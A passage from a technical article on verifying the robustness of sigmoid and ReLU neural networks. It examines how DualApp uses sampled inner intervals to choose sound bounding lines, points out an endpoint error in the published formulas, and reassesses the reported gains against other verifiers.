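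For an affine neuron, four such steps reach the same corner as one full step. For x₆, the fifth step corrects the overshoot by moving from (1, 1) to (0.75, 1), where x₆ is within 0.001 of its maximum. The sixth step moves back to the corner, so the verifier has to keep the best value found, not the last one. In the ReLU example, the downward search finds the minimum in one step. The upward search moves left to x = −1 and stays there, at a local maximum of 1.25, so further steps cannot reach 1.5.

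Random restarts can find the higher maximum. Any start to the right of x = 0.25 leads to 1.5, and these starts make up 37.5% of the region. The probability that all k restarts miss it is 0.625ᵏ, which is about 10% for five restarts and 1% for ten. Finding the highest maximum is much harder with more inputs. If a pre-activation is the sum of ten such functions, each with its own input, it has 2¹⁰ local maxima, and only about one random start in 18,000 leads to the highest. But missing it lowers the estimate only a little here. The true maximum is 15, the search from the centre reaches 12.5, and random starts reach 13.4 on average.

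Restarts also need longer or additional steps, because some pixels may have to cross the whole box, a distance of 2ε. For an affine neuron with equal-sized weights, one step of ε from a random start gets only 75% of the way to the end of the interval on average. A second step of the same length always reaches it.

If the verifier has already drawn a batch of samples, it can start each neuron's searches from the inputs that gave that neuron's smallest and largest values. Choosing these starting points takes no extra computation, and the resulting interval is at least as wide as the sampled one. The best sample may already lie near the highest maximum when the network has only a few input dimensions, but with 784 pixels it is unlikely to be a much better starting point than any other random input.

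Lew and Pavone instead take gradient steps from every sample. Their objective is the squared distance from the centre of the sampled set, scaled by the spread of the samples. For one neuron with centre c and sample variance v, the objective and its gradient are

(z(x) − c)²/v and 2(z(x) − c)∇z(x)/v

Samples above the centre therefore move up and samples below it move down, so a single batch extends both ends of the interval. The method keeps the original samples, so the interval cannot shrink.

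In tests on linear systems with three or four dimensions, one gradient step covered much more of the true reachable set than random sampling did. The method also consistently covered more on a tanh network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. For their spacecraft example, Lew and Pavone chose 100 samples and one step because more of either gave diminishing returns. All these systems have few inputs compared with an image, so the results do not show how many steps an image classifier needs.

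### Why the cost grows with the number of neurons

One batch of samples serves all neurons, but a gradient belongs to a single neuron, and so do the two inputs that the one-step algorithm derives from it. With kⱼ neurons in layer j, a pass between the input and a neuron in layer i takes about Σ kⱼkⱼ₋₁ multiplications, summed over j ≤ i. The two methods then take, up to a constant factor:

- n random draws: n Σᵢ kᵢkᵢ₋₁
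- one gradient step for every neuron: Σᵢ kᵢ Σ over j ≤ i of kⱼkⱼ₋₁

If the input and all m layers have width k, the totals are nmk² for sampling and k³m(m + 1)/2 for the gradient search. Doubling the width multiplies the computation by four for sampling and by eight for the gradient search.

The table gives the computation required for a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. Only the second layer needs a search, because the exact formula covers the first.

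| Search for all 1,024 second-layer neurons | Multiplications | Random draws for the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 2.5 billion | 1,300 |
| 20 steps in each direction | 66 billion | 36,000 |
| 20 steps in each direction, 10 starts | 660 billion | 360,000 |

The last row is close to the 350,000 draws that Marzari and colleagues use. For the affine neuron, that many draws still get only about 10% of the way to the ends of the interval. If deeper neurons are nearly affine over the region, the one-step search is a much better use of compute than more samples.

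Xue and colleagues found the one-step algorithm faster than 1,000 draws on simple fully connected networks and slower on complex convolutional ones, as we would expect from counting passes. The algorithm needs three passes per neuron, one backward for the gradient and two forward, so it needs fewer than 1,000 passes only on networks with fewer than about 330 neurons. The sigmoid networks in their main comparison have between 60 and 14,570 neurons. The same problem affects methods that improve sound bounds. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes optimising the bounds of intermediate layers as requiring a prohibitive amount of computation, since hidden neurons typically outnumber output neurons by several orders of magnitude.

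A verifier can save computation by skipping ReLUs whose outer interval lies entirely on one side of zero, since these are always on or always off and their relaxation is exact. It can also record the pre-activations of all neurons whenever it runs the network on an input optimized for one neuron, which gives an extra sample for every other neuron.

Lew and Pavone's objective avoids a separate search for each output by combining several outputs into one number, so each sample needs only one gradient. However, it rewards unusual combinations of values, not the extreme value of each neuron. It also scales by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which exists only if there are more samples than outputs.

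### Where the gradient gives no direction

An inactive ReLU has a slope of zero. In the small ReLU network from the first section, both first-layer pre-activations are exactly 0 at the centre, where common software also sets the slope of a ReLU to 0. The gradient of z₃ is then zero, so both steps stay at the centre and the algorithm returns the single value −1 instead of the real interval [−1, 1]. With enough steps, three quarters of random starts lead to the upper end. The other quarter begin where both ReLUs are inactive, so the search does not move. If only some of the ReLUs are inactive, the search moves, but the gradient omits what the inactive ones would contribute if they became active.

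Saturated sigmoids are less of a problem, because their slope σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is tiny but positive. The sign of a tiny gradient is as useful as that of a large one, whereas a step proportional to the gradient would hardly move. Rounding can remove this advantage. In single precision, σ(20) rounds to exactly 1, so the computed slope is 0. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1] and a neuron has the pre-activation

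z = σ(x₁) + 5σ(20 − 40x₂)

At the centre, the computed gradient with respect to x₂ is zero, so the search changes only x₁ and finds [5.27, 5.73]. The real interval is [0.27, 5.73].

Following a hidden neuron's gradient can also find a misclassification that an attack on the output misses. In the previous section's one-input network, the margin 1 − max(0, 1000x − 998) has zero gradient on almost the whole region, so an attack that starts there has no direction to follow. But the hidden neuron's pre-activation, 1000x − 998, has a slope of 1000 everywhere. One full step up this slope reaches x = 1, and running the whole network on that input reveals the misclassification.

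### Inner estimates that prove violations

An inner estimate can prove that a property is false, because every value in it really occurs, but it cannot prove that a property holds, however good the search. *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses such real values at the network's output. The method first runs existing attacks to find coarse adversarial examples, which simplify the remaining verification problem. An adversarial example at distance r shows that the nearest one is at most r away, and the method can compute the nearest one. The paper reports speedups of up to 69 times over tools based on constraint solving, with particularly large gains on adversarially trained networks.

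In Veriphi, the attack only filters out images before the verifier computes bounds. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, it found misclassified inputs for 40% of the images, and the average time per image fell from 1.21 to 0.22 seconds. The bounds for the other images stay the same because the attack does not estimate hidden intervals. Gradient search could give the sampling method of Marzari and colleagues wider inner intervals, but the proofs would still not be sound. The bounds of Xue and colleagues remain sound, and they suggest replacing their one-step search with more sophisticated attacks.

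*UR4NNV* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) computes inner sets for whole layers of ReLU networks. It represents a set of reachable values by the corners of a polytope (a convex body with flat faces). Applying a weight matrix and bias moves the corners. The algorithm then applies the ReLUs one coordinate at a time. If a coordinate is positive at some corners and negative at others, the algorithm randomly keeps one side. To keep the positive side, it replaces each negative corner with a point where a line from that corner to a positive one crosses zero. The new polytope lies inside the true set. The algorithm then repeats this with other random choices.

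In the small ReLU network, the input box becomes a diamond in the coordinates (z₁, z₂), with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). If the algorithm keeps the positive side both times and replaces the negative corners with (0, 0), the result is the triangle with corners (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). On this triangle, z₃ = a₁ + a₂ − 1 ranges over exactly its real interval, [−1, 1]. The gradient search from the centre found only −1.

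If such a polytope extends beyond the outputs that the property allows, the property is false. Lew and Pavone's convex hull of samples does not always justify this conclusion, because it is guaranteed to lie inside the reachable set only if that set is convex. The reachable set is always convex for one neuron but often not for several together. If the allowed region is not convex either, the hull can extend beyond it even though every reachable output is allowed.

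Liang and colleagues tested their tool, UR4NNV, on 44 tasks from ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs. Marabou, a complete verifier, proved one property and found the other 43 violated. UR4NNV found 39 of these violations, counting a task as solved if any of 20 runs succeeded. Running UR4NNV before Marabou reduced the total time from 52,515 to 10,861 seconds. Three tools based on outer sets solved none of the tasks, but they return "unknown" whenever the outer set leaves the allowed region, so they could not have found a violation. The experiments do not include a comparison with gradient attacks, which would have been more informative. The method also would not carry over directly to images, since a box has 32 corners with five inputs but about 10²³⁶ with 784.

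When UR4NNV finds no violation, it reports a confidence level, which is the share of sampled outputs that lie in the convex hull of all its polytopes. This level was close to 80% in one of three tests and around 40% in the other two. It measures how much of the sampled output the search has covered, not the probability that the property holds. Liang and colleagues recommend the tool mainly for finding violations.

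## Choosing sound bounds with the help of the inner interval

A line that fits the inner interval may cut through the activation function at a pre-activation that the search never reached. A verifier that uses such a line unchecked can report false proofs, as the sampling method of Marzari and colleagues can. But the verifier has a formula for the activation function, so it can check whether a line holds on the whole outer interval. DualApp, the tool that Wu and colleagues introduced and Xue and colleagues developed further, chooses each line in three steps:

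1. Propose a line that suits the inner interval.
2. Accept it if it holds on the whole outer interval.
3. Otherwise, fall back on a line that certainly holds there.

The inner interval therefore affects how tight the line is, while soundness depends only on the outer interval. Xue and colleagues justify the proposal with their theorem that narrower intervals allow tighter lines. The theorem does not quite apply here, because it concerns lines that only have to hold on the narrower interval. A guided line has to hold on the whole outer interval, so any verifier could have chosen it without the inner interval, which only helps in choosing among the valid lines.

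### The three cases

Let [l, u] be the outer interval and [p, q] the inner one, so that l ≤ p ≤ q ≤ u. Let k = (σ(u) − σ(l))/(u − l) be the slope of the chord on the outer interval. Like DeepCert and NeWise, DualApp compares k with the slopes of σ at l and u.

It also needs the two critical tangent points that CROWN computes for intervals that straddle zero. The tangent at d_U ≥ 0 passes through the left end of the curve, (l, σ(l)), and the tangent at d_L ≤ 0 passes through the right end, (u, σ(u)).

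If l ≥ 0, the function is concave on the whole interval and every tangent is a valid upper line, so we set d_U = l. Likewise, d_L = u if u ≤ 0. The rule is then as follows:

| Case | Condition | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | σ′(l) < k < σ′(u) | chord | tangent at min(p, d_L) |
| II | σ′(u) < k < σ′(l) | tangent at max(q, d_U) | chord |
| III | k exceeds both slopes | tangent at max(q, d_U) | tangent at min(p, d_L) |

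The maximum and minimum combine steps 2 and 3. If q is greater than d_U, DualApp uses the tangent at q. Otherwise, it uses the tangent at d_U, the valid tangent closest to the proposed one. The published formulas have a different endpoint in one place, which matters for soundness. A fourth case, with k below both slopes, cannot occur because the chord's slope is the average slope of the curve over the interval, and an S-shaped curve is flattest at one of the interval's ends.

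When the inner and outer intervals coincide, the tangents touch at u and l, and the rule gives exactly NeWise's lines. This happens in the first hidden layer, where the verifier has the real intervals. When the inner interval contains only the pre-activation on the unperturbed image, the rule is close to that of Xiao, Bai and colleagues, who draw the tangent at that point if it is valid.

### A tangent accepted and a tangent rejected

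For a sigmoid neuron with the outer interval [−2, 2], the chord has slope 0.190 and the curve has slope 0.105 at both ends, so this is Case III. The critical point d_U is about 0.92.

Suppose the largest pre-activation that the search found is 1. The proposed upper line is the tangent there, 0.197z + 0.534. DualApp accepts it because 1 is greater than d_U = 0.92. The verifier can also check the line without computing d_U. At z = −2, the tangent has height 0.141 and the sigmoid has height 0.119, so the tangent passes above the left end of the curve.

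If the search had found an inner right end of only 0.8, the proposed upper line would be the tangent there, 0.214z + 0.519. Its height at z = −2 is 0.091, which is below the curve, so DualApp would reject it and use the tangent at 0.92, 0.204z + 0.527, which meets the curve exactly at z = −2. DualApp mirrors this rule for the lower line. With an inner left end of −1, it accepts the tangent at −1 because −1 is less than d_L, which is about −0.92.

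NeWise would take the tangent at 2. If the real interval is [−1, 1], the guided line is much better, as the second section showed for the same two tangents. But in this example the guided line does not improve on the line that CROWN uses on this outer interval, the tangent at 0.92, which is slightly lower at z = −1 and only 0.0003 higher at z = 1.

### Why a poor estimate cannot make the bound unsound

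The rule is sound because of the function's shape. Suppose the outer interval straddles zero, and we take the tangent at some point t ≥ 0 as an upper line.

To the right of zero the function is concave, so the tangent lies on or above it. To the left of zero the function is convex, so the function minus the tangent is convex too, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. At z = 0 the difference is not positive, which leaves only z = l to check. The tangent's height there is

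σ(t) + σ′(t)(l − t)

and its derivative with respect to t is σ″(t)(l − t). Neither factor is positive for t ≥ 0, so the height never falls as t moves to the right. At t = d_U it equals σ(l). The tangent is therefore a sound upper line exactly when t ≥ d_U, and max(q, d_U) always satisfies this. The mirrored argument covers the lower line, and both arguments hold for tanh and arctan as well as for the sigmoid.

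This proof does not use the inner interval. If the search covers only 7% of the real interval, or returns an interval with its ends reversed, as a single gradient step can, the line will be badly chosen but still a sound bound. Both papers describe the soundness of individual neurons as ensured "statistically", which understates the guarantee, since it involves no probability.

Xue and colleagues publish a much less complete proof. They show that the chord is a sound upper line in Case I, using the fact that it meets the curve at both ends of the interval. For the lower line in Case I and both lines in the other two cases, they say only that the proof is similar. But a tangent usually does not meet the curve at both ends, so the argument for the chord does not apply to it. The omitted proofs include those for every tangent, and so for every line that the inner interval can influence.

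### The wrong endpoint in the published formula

One of the unproved cases contains an error. For the upper line in Cases II and III, both papers print a fallback tangent that passes through the curve at the inner left end, p, instead of the outer left end, l. This line is sound on [p, u] but not on [l, u]. If p is negative, it runs below the curve at every pre-activation to the left of p.

In this example, the outer interval is [−1, 4] and the inner interval is [−0.5, 0.2]. The chord over the outer interval has slope 0.143, which is between the sigmoid's slopes at the two ends, 0.018 and 0.197, so this is Case II. The line that passes through the curve at −0.5 and is tangent to it further right touches it at about 0.25. Because the inner interval's right end, 0.2, is smaller than this, the printed rule falls back on that line, which is 0.2462z + 0.5006. At z = −1 the line's value is about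 0.254, which is below the sigmoid's value of 0.269, so the line is not a sound upper bound. The correct fallback passes through (−1, 0.269) and is tangent to the curve at 0.49.

The acceptance test is also wrong, because it uses the same critical point. With an inner right end of 0.3, the printed test compares 0.3 with 0.25 and accepts the tangent at 0.3. That line has height 0.257 at z = −1, so it is unsound too.

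An error of this size can produce a false proof. Suppose a network has a connection that bypasses the neuron, and its margin is

0.26 + 0.3(z + 1) − σ(z)

If z really reaches −1, the margin there is −0.009 and the network is not robust. With the printed fallback line in place of σ(z), the smallest margin bound is 0.006, at z = −1, so the verifier would report a proof. With the correct line, the bound there is −0.009, so the verifier would return "unknown".

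This may well be a misprint. The papers introduce Case II as the mirror image of Case I, where the fallback tangent correctly passes through the outer right end. The method also accepts a proposed tangent only "if it is sound". The preprint's notation makes the slip easy because the subscript L marks the inner interval and U the outer one, but L can also suggest the left, or lower, end of an interval. Xue and colleagues renamed the subscripts but kept the endpoint.

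The formulas don't show which endpoint the experiments used. Wu and colleagues released the tool's code, and its fallback branch determines whether the reported results are sound. If the code follows the printed formula, some of the certified radii could be too large. In deeper layers, the inner interval almost never reaches the left end of the outer interval, so the error would affect nearly every fallback on an interval that straddles zero.

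### The four-layer network with guided lines

Both papers apply the rule to the small sigmoid network from the second section. The first hidden layer has exact intervals, so its lines and the outer intervals they give for x₅ and x₆ stay the same. These two neurons fall under Case II, so their lower lines are chords, and guidance can change only their upper lines.

A good inner estimate moves each upper tangent from the outer end to a point near the real end. The papers report that this reduces overestimation by 9.74% for y₁ and 0.27% for y₂.

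These figures appear to be percentage points of excess width. I checked them with the weights given earlier, using unrounded lines and tangents exactly at the real ends. For y₁, the calculation gives a reduction of 9.6 points, from 69% to 60%, which agrees well with the published figure. For y₂, it gives 7.6 points, far more than the published 0.27. Rounding may explain part of the difference, since the published upper end for y₂ without guidance is −0.746 and the unrounded lines give −0.758.

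The same calculation raises the first class's guaranteed lead from 0.803 to 0.828. The real intervals of the two outputs would give a lead of 1.051, so about nine tenths of the gap remains. Some of the remaining gap comes from the first hidden layer, where the lines are loose although the intervals are exact, and some comes from the chords. In a deeper network, the guided lines would also narrow the outer intervals of later layers, but this example has too few layers to show that.

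### Tangents at the end and tangents inside

Wu and colleagues support their choice of tangent point with a theorem. If the function is concave from the real right end onwards, the tangent there is lower over the whole real interval than any tangent that touches further right. The theorem is correct, and it explains why the guided line improves on NeWise's when the inner estimate is accurate. It does not compare the tangent at the right end with tangents that touch inside the real interval.

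We make that comparison for the sigmoid neuron with the real interval [1, 2] and the outer interval [0, 4], on which every tangent is a valid upper line. The table gives each line's height above the curve at both ends of the real interval, and the area between the line and the curve over that interval.

| Upper line | Touches at | Gap at 1 | Gap at 2 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeWise | 4 | 0.198 | 0.066 | 0.124 |
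| DeepCert | 1.81 | 0.031 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Guided, inner interval [1, 2] | 2 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Guided, inner interval [1.4, 1.6] | 1.6 | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

With a perfect inner estimate, the guided line has almost twice the gap area of DeepCert's line, which uses no estimate. The guided line is exact at z = 2, which helps if the worst input for the bound drives this neuron to its maximum. With the much shorter inner interval, the tangent touches near the middle of the real interval and the area falls by 70%. So an inner interval that misses most of the real one can still give a better line on average. This may partly explain why Xue and colleagues got their best results with gradient steps of 0.45ε rather than full steps, which usually give wider inner intervals.

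A short inner interval can also make the guided line looser than NeWise's. Suppose the outer interval is [−2, 2.2] and the real right end is 2, but the search reached only 1. At z = 2, the tangent at 1 is 0.047 above the curve, while NeWise's tangent at 2.2 is 0.0015 above it. In a nearly monotone network, where many neurons reach their maxima at the same input, gaps like this can outweigh the gain elsewhere.

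To keep the gap area small, a verifier could use both ends of the inner interval and draw the upper tangent at max((p + q)/2, d_U). By the midpoint argument from the third section, this line has the smallest gap area over the inner interval of all lines that are sound on the outer interval. DualApp instead uses only the right end for the upper line and only the left end for the lower line.

### Where the chord leaves no choice

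The inner interval cannot help choose a bound when one sound line is the tightest at every point between l and u, as happens on one side of many neurons. A sound upper line must be at least as high as the function at l and u, where the chord meets the curve, so it lies on or above the chord throughout the interval. If the chord is a sound upper bound, it is therefore the tightest one. Similarly, no sound lower line rises above the chord, so the chord is the tightest lower bound whenever it is a sound one.

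This determines the upper line in Case I and the lower line in Case II, leaving only one line to choose in each case. Any sigmoid neuron whose outer interval lies on one side of zero falls into one of these cases. An interval that straddles zero can too, if it extends much further on one side, as [−1, 4] does.

The chord often accounts for most of the remaining looseness. The chord over the outer interval [0, 4] leaves a gap area of 0.133 below the curve on the real interval [1, 2]. NeWise's two lines together have a gap area of 0.257. Replacing the upper tangent with the guided one at z = 2 reduces the total to 0.148, 90% of which comes from the chord. If the verifier could use the real interval instead of the outer one, the chord's gap area would be 0.008 and the total 0.023. Only a narrower outer interval can bring the chord closer to the curve.

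### Choosing the lower slope of a ReLU

Xue and colleagues restrict DualApp to S-shaped functions because, they say, other work has already covered ReLU networks comprehensively. The same idea is easy to apply to ReLU, although it can change only the slope α of the lower line. Since every α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, a verifier can use the inner interval to choose α without an acceptance test or a fallback.

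Suppose the outer interval is [−2, 1.5] and the real interval is [−0.5, 1.4]. CROWN's area rule sets α = 0 because more of the outer interval lies to the left of zero than to the right. Over the real interval, the area between the line a ≥ 0 and the function is 1.4²/2 = 0.98. With α = 1 the area would be 0.5²/2 = 0.125, about an eighth as much. An inner interval such as [−0.4, 1.3] is enough for the same rule to give α = 1.

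The chord on [−2, 1.5] adds a gap area of 1.015 over the real interval whichever slope the verifier chooses, so guidance reduces the total from 1.995 to 1.14. Lines drawn on the real interval would give a total of 0.475.

The gain is larger still for a ReLU that is always on. If the real interval is [0.2, 1] and the outer interval is [−1.2, 1.1], the area rule gives α = 0, and the lower line is 1 too low at z = 1. Any inner interval contains only positive values, which suggests α = 1, and that line is exact on the whole real interval. The verifier must still use the chord as the upper line, because it has not proved that the neuron is always on.

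A misleading inner interval can make the lower line looser, though the line is still sound. If the real interval is [−1.5, 0.6] and the search found only [−0.1, 0.3], the rule picks α = 1, with a gap area of 1.125 instead of 0.18. Even with a correct estimate, the rule only minimises the gap area at one neuron, which may not tighten the bound on the margin. A verifier that optimises its slopes, as α-CROWN does, could use the guided slope as a starting point.

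### Lines fitted to examples

DualApp's check is cheap because the verifier knows where an S-shaped function is convex and where it is concave. Many newer activation functions are not S-shaped. Swish, for example, is z·σ(z), which first falls and then rises. Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *LinSyn*, construct lines for such functions automatically from the function's definition. To find an upper line on a given interval, their tool takes four steps:

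1. Evaluate the function at evenly spaced points in the interval.
2. Solve a small linear program for the line with the least area beneath it that is on or above the function at all these points.
3. Search with a local optimiser for the point where the line is furthest below the function, and raise the line by that distance plus a tiny safety margin.
4. Ask a solver called dReal to prove that the line is now sound. If the proof fails, raise the line by another 10⁻⁶ and ask again.

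The solver bounds the gap between the line and the function with interval arithmetic, and splits the interval into smaller pieces where the bound is too loose. The tool uses a line only if the solver has proved it sound, so the first three steps can rely on samples and on a search that might miss the worst point.

Paulsen and Wang illustrate the method with the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5] and sample points at −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75. The best line for these four points is 0.204z + 0.511, which meets the curve at 0.25 and 1.5. (The paper's coefficients, 0.104 and 0.649, cannot be right, because they give a line below the function at two of the sample points.) Between 0.25 and 1.5 the line is below the curve, by up to 0.016 near z = 0.91. Raising it by this amount gives the sound tangent 0.204z + 0.527. Its gap area is 0.305, compared with 0.281 for the best possible line, the tangent at the midpoint.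 More sample points would reduce the difference.

Like DualApp, LinSyn first chooses a provisional line and then ensures soundness with a check over the whole outer interval. DualApp takes its samples from runs of the network, so they give information about which pre-activations occur. LinSyn instead samples the activation function evenly over the interval it receives. Its lines therefore adapt to the shape of the function but not to the real interval, and an overestimated interval loosens them just as it loosens VeriNet's minimal-area lines.

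The two tools also repair a failed proposal differently. LinSyn keeps the slope and moves the line, whereas DualApp switches to another tangent. For S-shaped functions, switching is better. On the outer interval [−1, 4], for example, the tangent at 0.2 is unsound and has to rise by 0.016 until it meets the curve at z = −1. The shifted line has slope 0.248, while DualApp's correct fallback passes through the same point with slope 0.236, so the fallback is lower everywhere to the right. However, shifting also works for functions with no known formula for a critical tangent point.

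A verifier could combine both ideas by minimising the area over the inner interval while requiring the line to be sound on the outer one. In LinSyn, this would change only the linear program's objective. The sample points that act as constraints would still have to cover the outer interval, and the solver would still check the result there.

Paulsen and Wang compare LinSyn with the verifier AutoLiRPA, which splits an unfamiliar function into simpler operations and bounds each one. For Swish, AutoLiRPA first bounds σ(z) and then the product of z and σ(z), so the second step does not use the fact that both factors depend on the same z. On [−1.5, 5.5], the resulting lower bound is the line −0.15z − 0.495. At z = 5.5, this bound is −1.32, while Swish is 5.48.

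For networks trained on MNIST, with ε = 8/255, LinSyn increased the share of images proved robust from 34% to 76% with Swish and from 1% to 72% with GELU, a similar function common in language models. For movie reviews, on a recurrent network that multiplies a sigmoid by a tanh, the share proved robust was 91% with LinSyn and 93% with AutoLiRPA. The sigmoid and tanh depend on different variables, so splitting their product loses little.

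The solver makes LinSyn slower. Each pair of lines typically takes less than a hundredth of a second, but the MNIST networks have 2,608 neurons, and every neuron needs new lines for every image. The total time rose from 15 to 796 seconds for the Swish network and from 359 to 814 seconds for the GELU network. Xue and colleagues object to this extra time. Their objection is reasonable for S-shaped functions, because comparing two heights at one end of the interval makes the solver unnecessary.

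For other functions, a tool can do the heavy computation once per activation function. It uses well-chosen lines for many example intervals to fit a rule that maps any interval to a line, then proves a limit on how far the rule's lines can cross the function. Shifting every line by that amount makes the rule sound, but a shift large enough for the worst interval loosens the lines on the others.

A solver check also protects against errors in hand-derived formulas. It would reject the fallback line printed for DualApp, since the line is below the sigmoid at z = −1. The paper by Paulsen and Wang also has an error in its ReLU formula, where the chord is printed as the lower bound and the lower line as the upper bound.

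## What guided bounds gained in tests

DualApp's guided lines gave larger certified radii than the unguided rules on almost every network tested. The lead over the best unguided rule was below 5% on 15 of the 16 networks in the main comparison, much smaller than the headline figures. The source of the gain is also in doubt, because tests of DualApp's own settings showed a gain even on networks whose intervals are exact.

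### Certified radii on 16 sigmoid networks

Xue and colleagues compared five ways of choosing lines: DualApp's rule and those of NeWise, DeepCert, VeriNet and RobustVerifier. They used ten convolutional and six fully connected sigmoid networks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. The published sizes run from 60 to 14,570 neurons. (The counts for the CIFAR-10 convolutional networks are those for MNIST's smaller images, and the largest of these networks should have 17,110.)

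For each network, the experiment averaged the certified radii of 100 randomly chosen test images. The search for each radius started at ε = 0.05 and took 15 bisection steps. DualApp estimated its inner intervals from 1,000 random draws per image. All five rules ran inside the same Python program, so the experiment compares bounding lines, not complete tools. It leaves out, for example, VeriNet's ability to split a problem into cases.

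The paper reports that DualApp's radius was 10.64% larger on average than the competing rules', and up to 66.53% larger. The average covers all 64 pairs of a network and a competing rule, and half of it comes from comparisons with RobustVerifier, the weakest rule in most of these tests. The table shows each baseline separately, and its last row compares DualApp with the best of the four rules on each network.

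| Baseline | Mean gain | Range | Mean, convolutional | Mean, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeWise | 7.2% | 1.88% to 22.99% | 4.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepCert | 7.5% | 0.23% to 29.95% | 9.1% | 4.9% |
| VeriNet | 6.4% | 0.47% to 29.40% | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| RobustVerifier | 21.4% | 2.96% to 66.53% | 19.1% | 25.2% |
| Best of the four | 3.4% | 0.23% to 19.38% | 4.5% | 1.4% |

NeWise was the strongest baseline on all ten convolutional networks. VeriNet was usually the strongest on the fully connected ones, and DualApp's lead over VeriNet there never reached 5%. DualApp's main advantage is that its single rule did well on both kinds of network.

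A single eight-layer convolutional network for MNIST accounts for much of the remaining gain. DualApp's average radius on it was 0.114, compared with 0.096 for NeWise and 0.088 for VeriNet. Without this network, DualApp's mean lead over the best baseline falls from 3.4% to 2.3%. The lead nearly disappears on the largest fully connected CIFAR-10 network, at 0.00428 for DualApp and 0.00427 for DeepCert. The paper doesn't report how much the radii vary across images, so we cannot tell whether leads this small would hold on another sample of 100 images.

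### The time that sampling takes

On the four-layer convolutional network for MNIST, the smallest of its kind in the main comparison, DualApp took 14.70 seconds and the other rules took about 1 second. On the eight-layer one, DualApp took 34 seconds and the others took 12, because the bounds themselves take much longer to compute in a deeper network. Across all 16 networks, DualApp was 3 to 42 times slower. The conference paper and the preprint describe different workstations but list identical times, so the times probably come from the preprint's machine.

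A verifier could instead run both NeWise's and VeriNet's rules and keep the larger radius for each image. Judging by the published times, this would be faster than DualApp on all 16 networks. DualApp's mean lead over the pair would be at most 3.4%, and probably a little less, because the better of the two rules can vary from image to image. The pair is a more informative baseline than any single rule.

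### A missing network and repeated rows

The preprint by Wu and colleagues contains the same 16 networks and one more, an eight-layer convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST. On that network, DualApp's average radius was 0.1412, 3% below NeWise's 0.1455. The conference paper leaves this network out and states that DualApp outperforms all four competitors in all cases. Including it would raise the other headline figures, the average gain to 11.4% and the largest gain to 71.22%, because RobustVerifier did so badly on it.

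Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to NeWise being optimal on monotone networks, but they do not check whether this network is monotone. DualApp also beat NeWise by 19% on the MNIST network with the same architecture.

The preprint lists 16 networks with tanh or arctan activations. On these, DualApp's radius was between 0.2% and 3.3% larger than VeriNet's, with a mean gain of 1.4%, so the large gains over VeriNet on convolutional networks seem to be specific to the sigmoid. DualApp tied with DeepCert on two convolutional tanh networks for CIFAR-10. On all 16 networks, its radius was more than 20% larger than that of NeWise, the best baseline on convolutional sigmoid networks.

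The conference paper's appendix adds 50 rows, but they are less reliable. Seven of its 16 sigmoid rows also appear in the arctan table, with the same radii for all five rules and the same running times. An eighth has all the same radii as a tanh row. Results for networks with different activation functions would not match this exactly, so one copy in each pair must be wrong. The figures above exclude the appendix.

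### Verified ratios against α,β-CROWN and ERAN

In a separate experiment, Xue and colleagues compared DualApp with two complete tools, α,β-CROWN and ERAN, which represents sets of values by polyhedra and intervals. The 24 networks came from ERAN's public collection. Half used sigmoid activations and half used tanh. Half were for MNIST and half for CIFAR-10, and many had been trained on attacked images. They measured the share of the first 100 test images that each tool proved robust at increasing values of ε.

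The abstract reports improvements of 100% to 1,000%. The largest in the text is 5,600%, over ERAN on a convolutional tanh network at ε = 0.012. The test used 100 images, so DualApp must have proved 57 robust and ERAN 1. The difference is large, but the percentage is so high mostly because ERAN's count was so small. If ERAN had proved 2 images robust, the same 57 would have been an improvement of 2,750%.

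On one fully connected sigmoid network for MNIST, DualApp's improvement over α,β-CROWN was 12.79% at ε = 0.04 and 244.44% at ε = 0.06. By the same arithmetic, the first figure corresponds to 97 images for DualApp against 86 for α,β-CROWN. The second fits 31 against 9, 62 against 18, or 93 against 27. DualApp's lead therefore grew from 11 images to at least 22, a smaller increase than the percentages suggest.

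Xue and colleagues attribute the growth to the fact that a larger ε increases overestimation, which would make inner intervals more useful. That may be part of the reason, but relative improvements also grow as the competing method's count approaches zero, whatever causes the lead.

### What α,β-CROWN could do then and now

The result against α,β-CROWN is surprising, because DualApp neither branches nor optimises its lines when it computes bounds, and α,β-CROWN can do both. Xue and colleagues do not state the time limit, number of optimisation steps or branching settings they used for α,β-CROWN. Its average time was between 0.9 and 4.5 seconds, depending on the data set and the type of network. These averages suggest that it did little or no branching, because a tool that branches until it reaches a time limit uses the whole limit on every image it cannot verify.

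The verifier may not have been able to branch usefully on these networks. According to *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024), earlier work on branching dealt mostly with ReLU networks, where splitting a neuron at zero makes it linear in both cases. But an S-shaped function stays curved wherever it is split. The paper's method, GenBaB, chooses the splitting point that minimises the total gap between the upper and lower bounding lines over both halves. It computes these points once per network and stores them in a table. GenBaB has since become part of α,β-CROWN. On a network with sine activations, it raised the share of verified cases from 4% to 60%. The sine is more strongly curved than a sigmoid, so the benefit may be smaller for S-shaped functions.

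α,β-CROWN can also split the input region itself. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on its use for control systems, describes it as processing tens of thousands of subregions at once on a graphics processor. The 2023 comparison is therefore weak evidence of how DualApp would do against the current α,β-CROWN. A verifier could also combine the two approaches by using guided lines within each part of a split problem.

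### Sample number and step length

DualApp has two settings, the number of random draws for the Monte Carlo algorithm and the step length for the gradient algorithm. Xue and colleagues varied both and recorded the average certified radius:

- With more draws, the radius rose and levelled off near 1,000. The running time grew in proportion to the number of draws.
- For the gradient algorithm, they tried steps from 0.05ε to ε in increments of 0.05ε. The radius was largest at about 0.45ε, and the step length had almost no effect on the running time.

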